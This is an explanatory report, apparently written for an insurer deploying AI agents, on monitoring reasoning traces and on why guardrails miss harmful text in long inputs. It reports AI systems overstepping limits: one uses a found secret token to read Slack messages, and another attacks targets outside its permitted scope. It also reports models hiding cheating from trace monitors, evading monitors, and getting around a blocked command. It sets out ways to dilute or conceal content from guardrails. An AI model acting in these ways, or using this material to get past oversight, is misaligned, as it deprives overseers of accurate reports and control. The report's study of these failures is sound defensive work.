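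Meta tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel and banking tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. Without a guardrail, 17.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. AlignmentCheck reduced this to 2.9 percent, and adding a small classifier that scans incoming text reduced it to about 1.8 percent.

The agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, 43.1 percent instead of 47.7 percent, so roughly one in ten tasks that would have succeeded now failed. Legitimate work often involves steps the user did not mention, and a judge can misclassify these as a change of goal. Meta ran the check on Llama 4 Maverick, so the deployer also pays for a second large model to read a record that grows with every step.

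It is unclear whether AlignmentCheck works as well with the hosted models in the table. It can still compare the user's request with the tool calls, which would catch the bank details example. But without a raw trace, it lacks the explanation that distinguishes an odd but necessary step from a hijacked one.

### A larger trace judge in 2026

OpenAI now uses judges of this kind on a much larger scale. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a test that replayed 54,218 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. A judge assessed the reasoning and rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

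The judge flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 percent) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135 percent) at severity 3 or above. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token in the settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation permitted this. A judge that checked only for harmful language would not flag this.

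OpenAI takes the lower count as evidence that Astra behaves better. But the judge relied on the trace, and Astra discloses less in its traces. A model that misbehaved just as often but wrote less about it would also get fewer flags. Tests based on actions support OpenAI's interpretation more strongly. In one, a second model blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

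These flags do not show how much misconduct the judge missed, because nobody had labelled the 54,218 tasks in advance. Meta could calculate a success rate on AgentDojo because it knew which tasks contained an attack.

### Why reasoning might reveal intentions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, makes the case for treating a trace as evidence. It gives two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model intends.

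One reason a reasoning trace can be informative is that the model uses it as working memory. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to require this, part of the plan should appear in the trace.

Models also tend to reason openly out of habit, learned from human writing, even when they could manage without it. This habit can make reasoning visible on easier tasks, but it is less dependable because training could change it without making the model less capable.

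A judge needs only enough evidence to predict or detect misbehaviour, so neither reason requires the trace to be complete or honest. A trace that omits half of the model's reasons can still reveal a forbidden action. Monitorability is the extent to which reading the trace lets a judge predict or detect misbehaviour.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that this property could disappear. More reinforcement learning could produce reasoning that people cannot follow, training could reward models for hiding their intentions, and new designs could let models reason without writing text. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, which described trace monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

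Fortune (2026) has since reported that OpenAI used a looped Transformer in Astra. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

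### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI uses a set of tests from Guan and colleagues (2025). A model performs a task, and a judge then answers a question about what the model did. OpenAI knows the correct answer, so it can count the judge's errors.

The questions cover three kinds of evidence. In an intervention test, OpenAI changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the judge decides whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model works on a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem, and the judge identifies the steps the model took. In an outcome test, the judge predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

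The score rewards a judge for both detecting the property and not imagining it:

$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the judge's recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is 1 minus its false-alarm rate. A judge that detects 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A judge that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores zero. OpenAI also filters out noisy items before calculating the scores for intervention tests.

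OpenAI ran the tests with three judges, which differed in what they could read besides the model's input. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at similar output lengths.

| What the judge reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Tool calls, their results and the final output only | Higher |
| The trace, tool calls and outputs together | Lower at most output lengths |

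For both models, judges that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the decrease narrows the advantage of reading the trace but does not eliminate it.

Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, information in the prompt changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that information. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described getting around the rule. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording misleads a judge whether or not it is deliberate.

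Part of the improvement for judges that saw only actions came from Astra being more open. In two tests, its final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. In the impossible coding tasks, the difference arose because the judge wrongly accused GPT-5.6 Sol more often, so it is not evidence that Astra was more open.

An insurer that uses Astra through OpenAI's interface has roughly the same information as the judge that sees only actions, perhaps with a summary. The reported decrease mainly affects OpenAI's own monitor, which reads the full record. The insurer's judge may do slightly better with Astra than with the previous model, but OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort as the judge, and a cheaper one may not match it.

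According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually suspicious enough to catch without the reasoning trace. Subtler misconduct is harder to recognise. An agent that does a poor job on purpose acts much like one that could not do better, and the reasoning might be the only way to tell them apart.

### Less need to write, more control over what is written

The necessity argument weakens as models get better at working without a reasoning trace. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model completed far more tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks models can manage without a trace may have grown about tenfold. Deployers cannot switch Astra's reasoning off, but the model can still write very little when a task does not require more.

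A higher reasoning effort setting would usually produce longer traces, which are generally easier to monitor. A deployer can change this setting, but doing so is expensive because the provider bills for all the hidden reasoning. With a hosted model, the benefit goes to the provider's monitor.

OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. Its test suite, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions such as to write the reasoning only in lowercase letters. OpenAI wants models to score low. Following these instructions is harmless in itself, but a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor.

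OpenAI earlier reported that reasoning models struggled to control their traces, and took this as support for monitoring. That finding does not hold for Astra. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. The comparison uses traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control.

Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, although in one set of tests a sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly all of the sabotage. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI stresses that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company still says it needs ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

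The September figures are for GPT-6 Astra. They differ greatly from those for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why training against the judge can backfire

If a judge can detect bad intentions in a trace, training the model to avoid them seems an obvious next step. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. A developer could subtract a penalty whenever the judge objects to the trace:

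$$R = R_{\text{task}}(y) - \lambda\,m(z)$$

Here $y$ is what the model does, $z$ is its trace, $m(z)$ is 1 if the judge objects and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points for cheating on a test and 4 for honest work that only partly succeeds, and loses 5 if the judge objects. Cheating earns 5 points if the trace mentions it and the full 10 if it does not, so the training most rewards cheating that the trace leaves out.

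In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often continued to cheat, so the judge raised fewer alarms. This is worse than having no penalty, because the developer loses the means of finding out about the cheating that remains.

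OpenAI says its practice is to keep traces away from the automated graders that set rewards during reinforcement learning. It is "fairly confident" that these graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces. Controllability still rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is also quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise. It found a correlation between the rise and the ability to work without a trace, but has not identified a cause.

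Keeping graders from seeing the traces therefore removes one known danger but does not guarantee that the traces stay informative. Korbak and colleagues had noted that the pressure could also be indirect. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, training the answers to look acceptable may also change how the model reasons.

Privacy training may create a similar conflict. Puerto and colleagues reduced leaks by teaching small models to follow instructions about their reasoning. This ability is close to the one CoT-Control measures, which OpenAI wants to keep low. A deployer who trains an open-weight model to keep personal data out of its traces should test whether a judge can still detect misconduct in those traces.

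Running a judge on live traffic does not by itself create training pressure, because blocking a tool call leaves the model unchanged. The pressure arises if someone later uses the judge's verdicts on traces as rewards or trains only on traces that passed. An insurer that fine-tunes its own model can avoid this by keeping those verdicts out of the training data and rewarding correct actions instead.

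### A clean trace is weak evidence

A model can mention a rule in its reasoning trace and still break it. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs likely to provoke a violation, Astra considered the limits of its task in every trace but still often attacked targets outside them. A judge that treated "I should stay within scope" as reassurance would therefore have been wrong many times. Astra also frequently asked for permission, and in 27 percent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Its traces often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

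A suspicious trace should therefore carry more weight than a clean one. If the insurer's assistant writes that it will change the bank details because of an instruction in the surveyor's report, the application should stop, even if the tool call looks routine. If the trace is clean or empty, or a summary of it is reassuring, the application should still check the tool call against the customer's request and the insurer's rules.

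The insurer can request summaries from a hosted model by changing a setting. Putting a judge before each tool call requires restructuring the application if it has no check there, but it lets the insurer compare actions with the request whether or not it can read the reasoning. To read the raw trace as well, the insurer would have to move to a model such as gpt-oss or reach a special agreement with its provider.

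## Why do guardrails miss harmful text in long inputs?

A guardrail may miss a harmful passage in a long text even if it can read the whole text. Suppose one letter in the insurer's claim file contains a 100-word threat against a surveyor. A guardrail that flags the letter when checking it alone may fail to flag it when checking a 100-page file that includes it.

Three problems can cause this, and each needs a different test.

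| Cause | What goes wrong | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The software drops part of the text before the guardrail reads it | Place the passage before and after the cut-off point |
| Dilution | The passage makes up only a small share of the text | Keep the length fixed and change the share |
| Length itself | The guardrail is less reliable on long text, whatever the share | Keep the share fixed and change the length |

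The simplest reason is truncation. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model, accepts only 512 tokens, or little more than one page, according to *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025). Deployers have to split longer documents or leave the rest unchecked. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports a test in which a 256-token limit in part of another guardrail cut off the answer it was meant to check in every input over 1,000 tokens. A guardrail still returns a verdict when its input is truncated, so a "safe" verdict may apply only to the first page.

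A larger context window solves truncation. It does not solve the other two problems, which affect guardrails that receive every word.

### A harmful passage in harmless text

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark to test guardrails on long inputs. They took labelled prompts and responses from 17 existing safety benchmarks and surrounded each with harmless text to bring it to one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 tokens. The longest inputs are about 110 pages, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word.

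Chen and colleagues took harmless filler text from English Wikipedia, discarding any piece that any of several guardrails flagged. They put the labelled passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between, and chose filler either at random or on a related subject. This produced 30,400 samples, of which 17,600 are unsafe. Because the filler is harmless, adding more of it doesn't change the correct verdict on a passage.

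Across the 15 guardrail configurations, unsafe recall averaged 73 percent at 256 words, 61 percent at 1,024, 44 percent at 4,096, 31 percent at 16,384 and 23 percent at 32,768. More than half of the 50-point loss occurred by 4,096 words, or about 14 pages. Safe recall fell by only 1.3 points on average over the same range.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
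|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 83.75% | 56.94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 81.12% | 79.94% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 67.19% | 77.81% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.00% | 70.09% | 32.41% | 89.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% | 92.62% | 98.62% |

A guardrail's performance on short text does not reliably predict its performance on long text. WildGuard did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard at 256 words, but at 4,096 words it caught only 14 percent of unsafe samples, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81 percent. YuFeng-XGuard, the best guardrail for reasoning traces in the *TRACE* benchmark, scored 51 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest.

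Reasoning before giving a verdict does not by itself explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up, because two other reasoning guardrails fell steeply: GuardReasoner-8B from 88 to 45 percent and NemotronReasoning-4B from 77 to 15 percent. The OpenAI model is also the largest of those tested and has a different base model, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of reasoning, size and base model.

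Stricter settings help less on long inputs than the short-text results suggest. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 88 percent of harmful text at 256 words but only 33 percent at 32,768 words, well below what its loose mode caught on the shortest inputs.

### Why stable safe recall is misleading

Many guardrails return "safe" more often as the input grows, so the small average change in safe recall does not mean that they still judge safe text as well as before. PolyGuard's safe recall rose by 11 points while its unsafe recall fell by 42. ShieldGemma marked every sample safe from 16,384 words onwards, which gave it perfect safe recall and zero unsafe recall.

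A deployer could easily miss this. If the insurer judges its guardrail by how many customers complain about wrongly blocked requests, the guardrail will seem to improve as claim files get longer, even though it catches less harmful text.

A few guardrails showed the opposite pattern, and their losses come largely from output that software could not read as a verdict. At 32,768 words, WildGuard produced such output for about 40 percent of samples, NemotronGuardV3 for 36 percent, NemotronGuardV2 for 7 percent and gpt-oss-safeguard for 6.5 percent. Chen and colleagues scored every unreadable output as an error, so these outputs lower both unsafe and safe recall. Formatting problems may therefore explain part of the drop for gpt-oss-safeguard.

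Formatting does not explain WildGuard's near-total failure. Even if every unreadable output had come from an unsafe sample, WildGuard would have caught fewer than 1 percent of the remaining unsafe samples.

The effect of an unreadable output depends on the application. If the insurer's software lets text through when it finds no verdict, the result is the same as a missed detection. A simple setting change would make the software treat unreadable output as an alarm, but with WildGuard this would also block many harmless long documents.

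Recall also depends on where the unsafe passage appears. On the input side, average unsafe recall was higher for passages at the start or end than for those in between, by about 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. A tester who always puts the unsafe passage at the beginning will therefore overestimate a guardrail's recall. Filler on a related subject had a smaller effect, raising recall by about 2 to 4 points.

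### Separating dilution from length

The share of an input taken up by the unsafe passage is

$$s = \frac{|x_n|}{L}$$

where $|x_n|$ is the number of words in the passage and $L$ is the number of words in the whole input. For the 100-word threat in the claim file, the share at the two ends of the benchmark would be

$$\frac{100}{256} \approx 39\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{32{,}768} \approx 0.3\%$$

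When an input is 128 times longer, the same harmful passage makes up a share of it that is 128 times smaller. In the benchmark, guardrails caught 74 percent of unsafe prompts that made up at least half of the input and 32 percent of those that made up less than half a percent. For unsafe responses, the figures were 84 and 34 percent.

These figures don't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length, because the unsafe passage usually makes up a smaller share of a longer input. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second set of 8,800 samples in which copies of the unsafe passage fill the entire input, so its share is 100 percent at every length. For example, a 100-word passage appears about 328 times in a 32,768-word input.

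| What fills the rest of the input | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless text | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 |

The averages for harmless text differ by 2 to 3 points from those for the 15 configurations, but the fall is almost the same. Without dilution, the fall is only about a third as large, so most of it depends on harmless text surrounding the passage. Repetition already gives a 9-point advantage at 256 words because even a short input can contain a lot of filler.

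The control is imperfect because hundreds of copies give the guardrail hundreds of chances to detect the passage. Length might therefore cause a drop of more than 18 points when the passage appears only once. Few real documents repeat a passage this way. The result supports dilution as the main cause, but it does not show exactly how much of the drop comes from dilution and how much from length.

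An earlier study, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), provides the complementary test by keeping the length fixed and changing the share of harmful sentences. It gave three general-purpose models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked them to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5 to 50 percent of each.

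At every length, the models found a larger share of the harmful sentences when those made up more of the list. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall and precision fell. The models could estimate roughly how many sentences were harmful but were worse at identifying which ones. These were small general models working on disconnected sentences, so the percentages do not apply to guardrails, but diluting harmful text with harmless text has the same effect on them.

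Length alone can also make a model less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using maths, coding and question-answering tasks. They inserted irrelevant text between each question and the information needed to answer it. In one test with about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite that information exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy fell by 24 percent compared with the short version.

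Du and colleagues then replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In the strictest version, they prevented two open models from attending to the filler, so only the distance between the information and the question changed. At 30,000 tokens, both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task. Three commercial models tested with blank spaces generally lost less. None of these tasks involved moderation, but the results make it plausible that length accounts for some of the 18-point drop in the repetition test. Chen and colleagues also suggest that context-window limits and difficulty handling text positions beyond those common in training may contribute.

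### From attention to verdict

To find out how dilution changes a verdict, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guardrails: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuardV2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode, and YuFeng-XGuard. They did not examine WildGuard, which failed almost completely, or gpt-oss-safeguard, which held up best.

When a language model processes a token, it draws information from earlier tokens in proportion to numbers called attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the text leaves less for the rest. For the last token before the verdict, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention went to the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else, such as the guardrail's instructions.

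1. As the input grows from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe passage falls to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The filler takes up more and more of the total.
2. The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores narrows in all six guardrails.
3. For some samples the margin drops below zero, and the verdict changes from unsafe to safe.

As the input gets longer, attention to the unsafe passage falls much less than the passage's share of the text, which becomes 128 times smaller for a passage of fixed size. The guardrails therefore still distinguish the unsafe passage from the filler, but too weakly to keep classifying the input as unsafe.

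Guardrails still catch some harmful passages after dilution because those passages started with larger margins. Suppose, for example, extra filler lowers every margin by 3 points. A blatant threat with a margin of +5 falls to +2, and the guardrail still marks it unsafe. A veiled threat with a margin of +1 falls to −2, and the guardrail marks it safe.

When copies of the unsafe passage filled the input, attention on the passage was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins did not generally decline. This fits the explanation, since neither of the first two steps occurs without dilution. It also suggests that much of the 18-point drop in the repetition test comes from guardrails outside this group of six.

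### Checking the explanation

Attention, margins and recall might all fall simply because the input gets longer, without one affecting another. Chen and colleagues checked this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after allowing for a third:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two of the measurements, such as attention and the margin, $z$ is the logarithm of the input length, and each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation. The data were 48 points, each an average for one of six guardrails at one of eight lengths.

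| Measurements compared | Ordinary correlation | After allowing for length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The correlations weaken but remain substantial. At a given length, a guardrail that puts more attention on the unsafe passage tends to have a larger margin and catch more unsafe samples, so length alone does not explain the correlations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that lower attention causes the errors. The 48 points also come from only six guardrails, so they are not independent, and other differences between the guardrails could contribute.

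### The attention heads that find the passage

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which calculate attention weights separately. In the six guardrails, the 5 percent of heads with the most attention on the unsafe passage accounted for 28 to 52 percent of all attention on it.

A head might put a lot of attention on the passage simply because the passage is long. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues compared attention per token:

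$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}} / |\text{passage}|}{A_{\text{filler}} / |\text{filler}|}$$

$A$ is the attention on each part of the text, and the vertical bars give that part's length. If a head puts 2 percent of its attention on a 100-token passage and 40 percent on 10,000 tokens of filler, each token in the passage receives five times as much attention as each token of filler, so $\sigma = 5$. A value near 1 means that tokens in the passage and the filler receive about the same attention.

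Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by this ratio at every length and selected the 5 percent that most consistently ranked highest. Most of these heads lie between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the model's layers.

The researchers then compared each guardrail with the general-purpose model it was built from. Attention heads ranked similarly in both, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74 on the longest inputs. But the top 5 percent of heads accounted for more of the attention on the unsafe passage in the guardrails, by 8 to 20 percentage points. Safety training appears to strengthen heads that could already find relevant passages instead of creating new ones. A guardrail may therefore inherit some of its ability to handle long text from its base model.

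### Two interventions

To test whether attention affects the verdict or only correlates with it, Chen and colleagues also changed what the guardrails could attend to. They used unsafe samples of about 8,000 to 32,000 words.

In one experiment, hiding all the filler and leaving only the unsafe passage and the guardrail's template visible raised unsafe recall from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. Hiding the passage and leaving an equal amount of random filler visible lowered recall to 24.0 percent. Shortening the visible text therefore does not help unless the unsafe passage stays visible. The 24 percent recall without the passage also suggests that some "unsafe" verdicts on long inputs do not depend on it.

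The other experiment kept the full input but multiplied the selected heads' attention on the unsafe passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. This is direct evidence that the selected heads influence the verdict. But increasing their attention helped much less than hiding the filler, so weak attention in these heads explains only part of the problem.

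Both experiments require knowing where the unsafe passage is, so the insurer could not use either as a fix. Chen and colleagues used the results to design two methods that do not need this information, one of which checks the text in smaller pieces.

### Filler other than Wikipedia

The insurer's inputs are not much like encyclopedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the six guardrails with 800 passages and three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles.

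| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Recall fell as inputs got longer in all three cases. It fell most, by 41 points, on conversations, which most resemble the insurer's chat histories and correspondence. Even with code, where the guardrails did best, they missed about half of the unsafe samples at the longest length.

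### What other studies find

Kasundra and colleagues report much better results for AprielGuard, a guardrail they developed. They tested it on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including case reports and long conversations with unsafe material inserted. It caught 96 percent of safety risks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe inputs. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, it caught 78 percent of the risks, which is further evidence that reasoning does not always help with long text.

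This shows that a guardrail can do well on one long-text test, but its developers built the test and report no other guardrail's score on it. The test may be easier than the benchmark from Chen and colleagues. More than half of the test's inputs were under 16,000 tokens.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026), an independent study, also found large differences between models. It tested seven models as monitors of AI agents in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Average performance declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no single model followed that pattern. The 50-point average loss among guardrails likewise combines one that lost 15 points with another that lost 86, so the insurer cannot use the average to predict how its own guardrail will perform.

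Long inputs can also cause monitors to raise false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, artificially lengthened agent sessions from a bank transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. Raising the alarm threshold would not fix such a monitor, because it would remove correct alarms before false ones.

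### How far the measurements reach

Chen and colleagues built their inputs artificially, placing one compact unsafe passage in otherwise harmless text. Real harm may be spread over several messages that each look innocent, and the benchmark does not measure how well guardrails detect that. Safe recall may also look better than it would be in practice, because guardrails from the group being tested had already cleared every piece of filler, whereas a real claim file contains descriptions of injuries, accusations of fraud and angry letters.

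All 15 configurations use open-weight guardrails, so the results may not carry over to providers' private classifiers. The benchmark's inputs are also much shorter than the largest context windows allow. The longest contain about 44,000 tokens, less than 5 percent of the 922,000 that GPT-6 Astra accepts as input. In a 922,000-token input, the 100-word threat would make up about 0.014 percent of the text, roughly one-twentieth of its share in the longest benchmark inputs.

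The nearest evidence at that scale comes from *Classifier Context Rot*, an Anthropic Fellows Program study that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of whether records of coding agents' work contained dangerous actions. Adding 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the dangerous action made the judges miss it 2 to 30 times as often. These models are far larger than the guardrails in the benchmark, and the whole record fits in their context windows. The prompt was similar to the one Anthropic uses for its own automated monitoring, and records of real coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens.

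## Can chunking, better probes or retraining restore detection in long inputs?

Harmless text around a harmful passage causes most of the missed detections in long inputs, so the simplest fix is to run the guardrail on shorter pieces of the input. The insurer can do this with its existing guardrail. Other fixes change how the guardrail distributes its attention, train it on longer examples, or use the guarded model's activations instead of its text.

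### Checking the text in pieces

Chunking means splitting a long text into pieces, checking each one separately and combining the verdicts. Chen and colleagues cut an input of $|x|$ words into pieces of $W$ words, without overlap, so the number of pieces is

$$N = \lceil |x| / W \rceil$$

Chunking splits an input into pieces and classifies the whole input as unsafe if any piece is judged unsafe. In the longest claim file, the 100-word threat makes up 0.3 percent of the text. With 256-word pieces, it makes up 39 percent of the piece that contains it, unless a cut splits the threat.

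The figures below are F1 scores averaged over the six guardrails whose internals Chen and colleagues examined.

| Input length | Whole text | 128-word pieces | 256-word pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 |

Chunking nearly doubled F1 on the longest inputs but did not improve it on the shortest. It also raised average F1 from 47 to 71 when the filler was real chatbot conversation, the kind of text in which harmful passages were hardest to detect.

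The insurer can chunk inputs by changing a setting if its guardrail software lets it choose a piece size. Otherwise, someone has to write a short program that splits the text and runs the existing check on each piece.

### Sharpening the guardrail's attention

The second repair from Chen and colleagues leaves the text whole and changes the guardrail's calculations. Sharpening exaggerates the preference that some attention heads have for harmful passages. It divides the raw attention scores $s_j$ in the selected heads by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before converting them into weights:

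$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

Suppose each token in a 100-token threat has a raw score of 2, and each of 10,000 filler tokens has a score of 0. At the normal temperature of 1, each threat token gets about 7 times the weight of a filler token, and the whole threat gets 7 percent of the attention. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises to about 55, and the threat gets 35 percent. This doesn't require knowing where the threat is, because the attention head already gives those tokens higher scores.

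Sharpening helps less than chunking on very long inputs. The best single setting raised average F1 at 32,768 words from 40 to 56.

The insurer can use this method only with an open-weight guardrail it runs itself, because the method requires control over the guardrail's attention calculations. That makes it a component change, and it does not need access to the guarded model's internals.

### Choosing the repair by length

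Because the best setting varies with the length of the input, Chen and colleagues added a routing step:

1. The guardrail checks the whole text. If it finds the text unsafe, that verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the software looks up the length of the text, and whether it is a prompt or a response, in a table of the best settings for that guardrail. The table can also recommend doing nothing.
3. The guardrail checks the text again with the recommended setting.

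They filled in the table using 70 percent of the passages in their benchmark and tested on the rest. They also tested on four other collections. Two consist entirely of attacks in long prompts, and the other two consist entirely of long responses.

| Guardrail | Average gain from chunking | Average gain from sharpening |
|---|---:|---:|
| NemotronGuardV3 | +40.01 | +26.76 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | +39.98 | +28.08 |
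| Llama Guard 3 | +26.36 | +11.46 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.68 | +6.21 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | +1.75 | +1.56 |
| PolyGuard | −0.08 | +1.29 |
| Average | +21.79 | +12.56 |

The gains are in points, averaged over the five test sets. Three sets use F1, and the two attack sets use unsafe recall, which does not penalise false alarms. Chunking's average gain on the three F1 sets alone is also about 22 points, so using recall for the other two does not inflate its overall result.

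PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing because they already averaged 82 and 87 without any repair. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain comes from one attack set, where its recall rose from 11 to 100 percent. Its original failure there was largely a formatting problem, because software could not read 88 percent of its outputs. On the other four sets, chunking raised its scores by about 6 points on average.

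Most deployers could skip the routing table. One fixed chunking setting raised the average over all five sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and full routing raised it only to 83.6. Building the table also requires labelled examples at every length, which the insurer probably doesn't have.

For 256-word texts, chunking with routing processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check, and for 32,768-word texts it processed 2.94 times as many. Most texts go through the guardrail twice, and each piece needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions. Sharpening needed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as a single check.

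### How false alarms add up

Every piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe pieces, and errors on different pieces are independent, the share of safe documents it flags is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

When a document is split into 128 pieces, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per piece becomes about 12 percent per document. A rate of 1 percent per piece, which would be excellent on a short-text benchmark, becomes about 72 percent.

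Chen and colleagues measured how this works in practice. These are the averages for six guardrails using 256-word pieces:

| Input length | Pieces | Safe inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 256 words | 1 | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 16 | 27.8% |
| 16,384 words | 64 | 39.1% |
| 32,768 words | 128 | 45.4% |

At the last of these rates, 1,000 harmless claim files would produce about 450 false alarms. Smaller pieces cause more false alarms. With 64-word pieces, the guardrails flagged 75 percent of safe inputs at the longest length.

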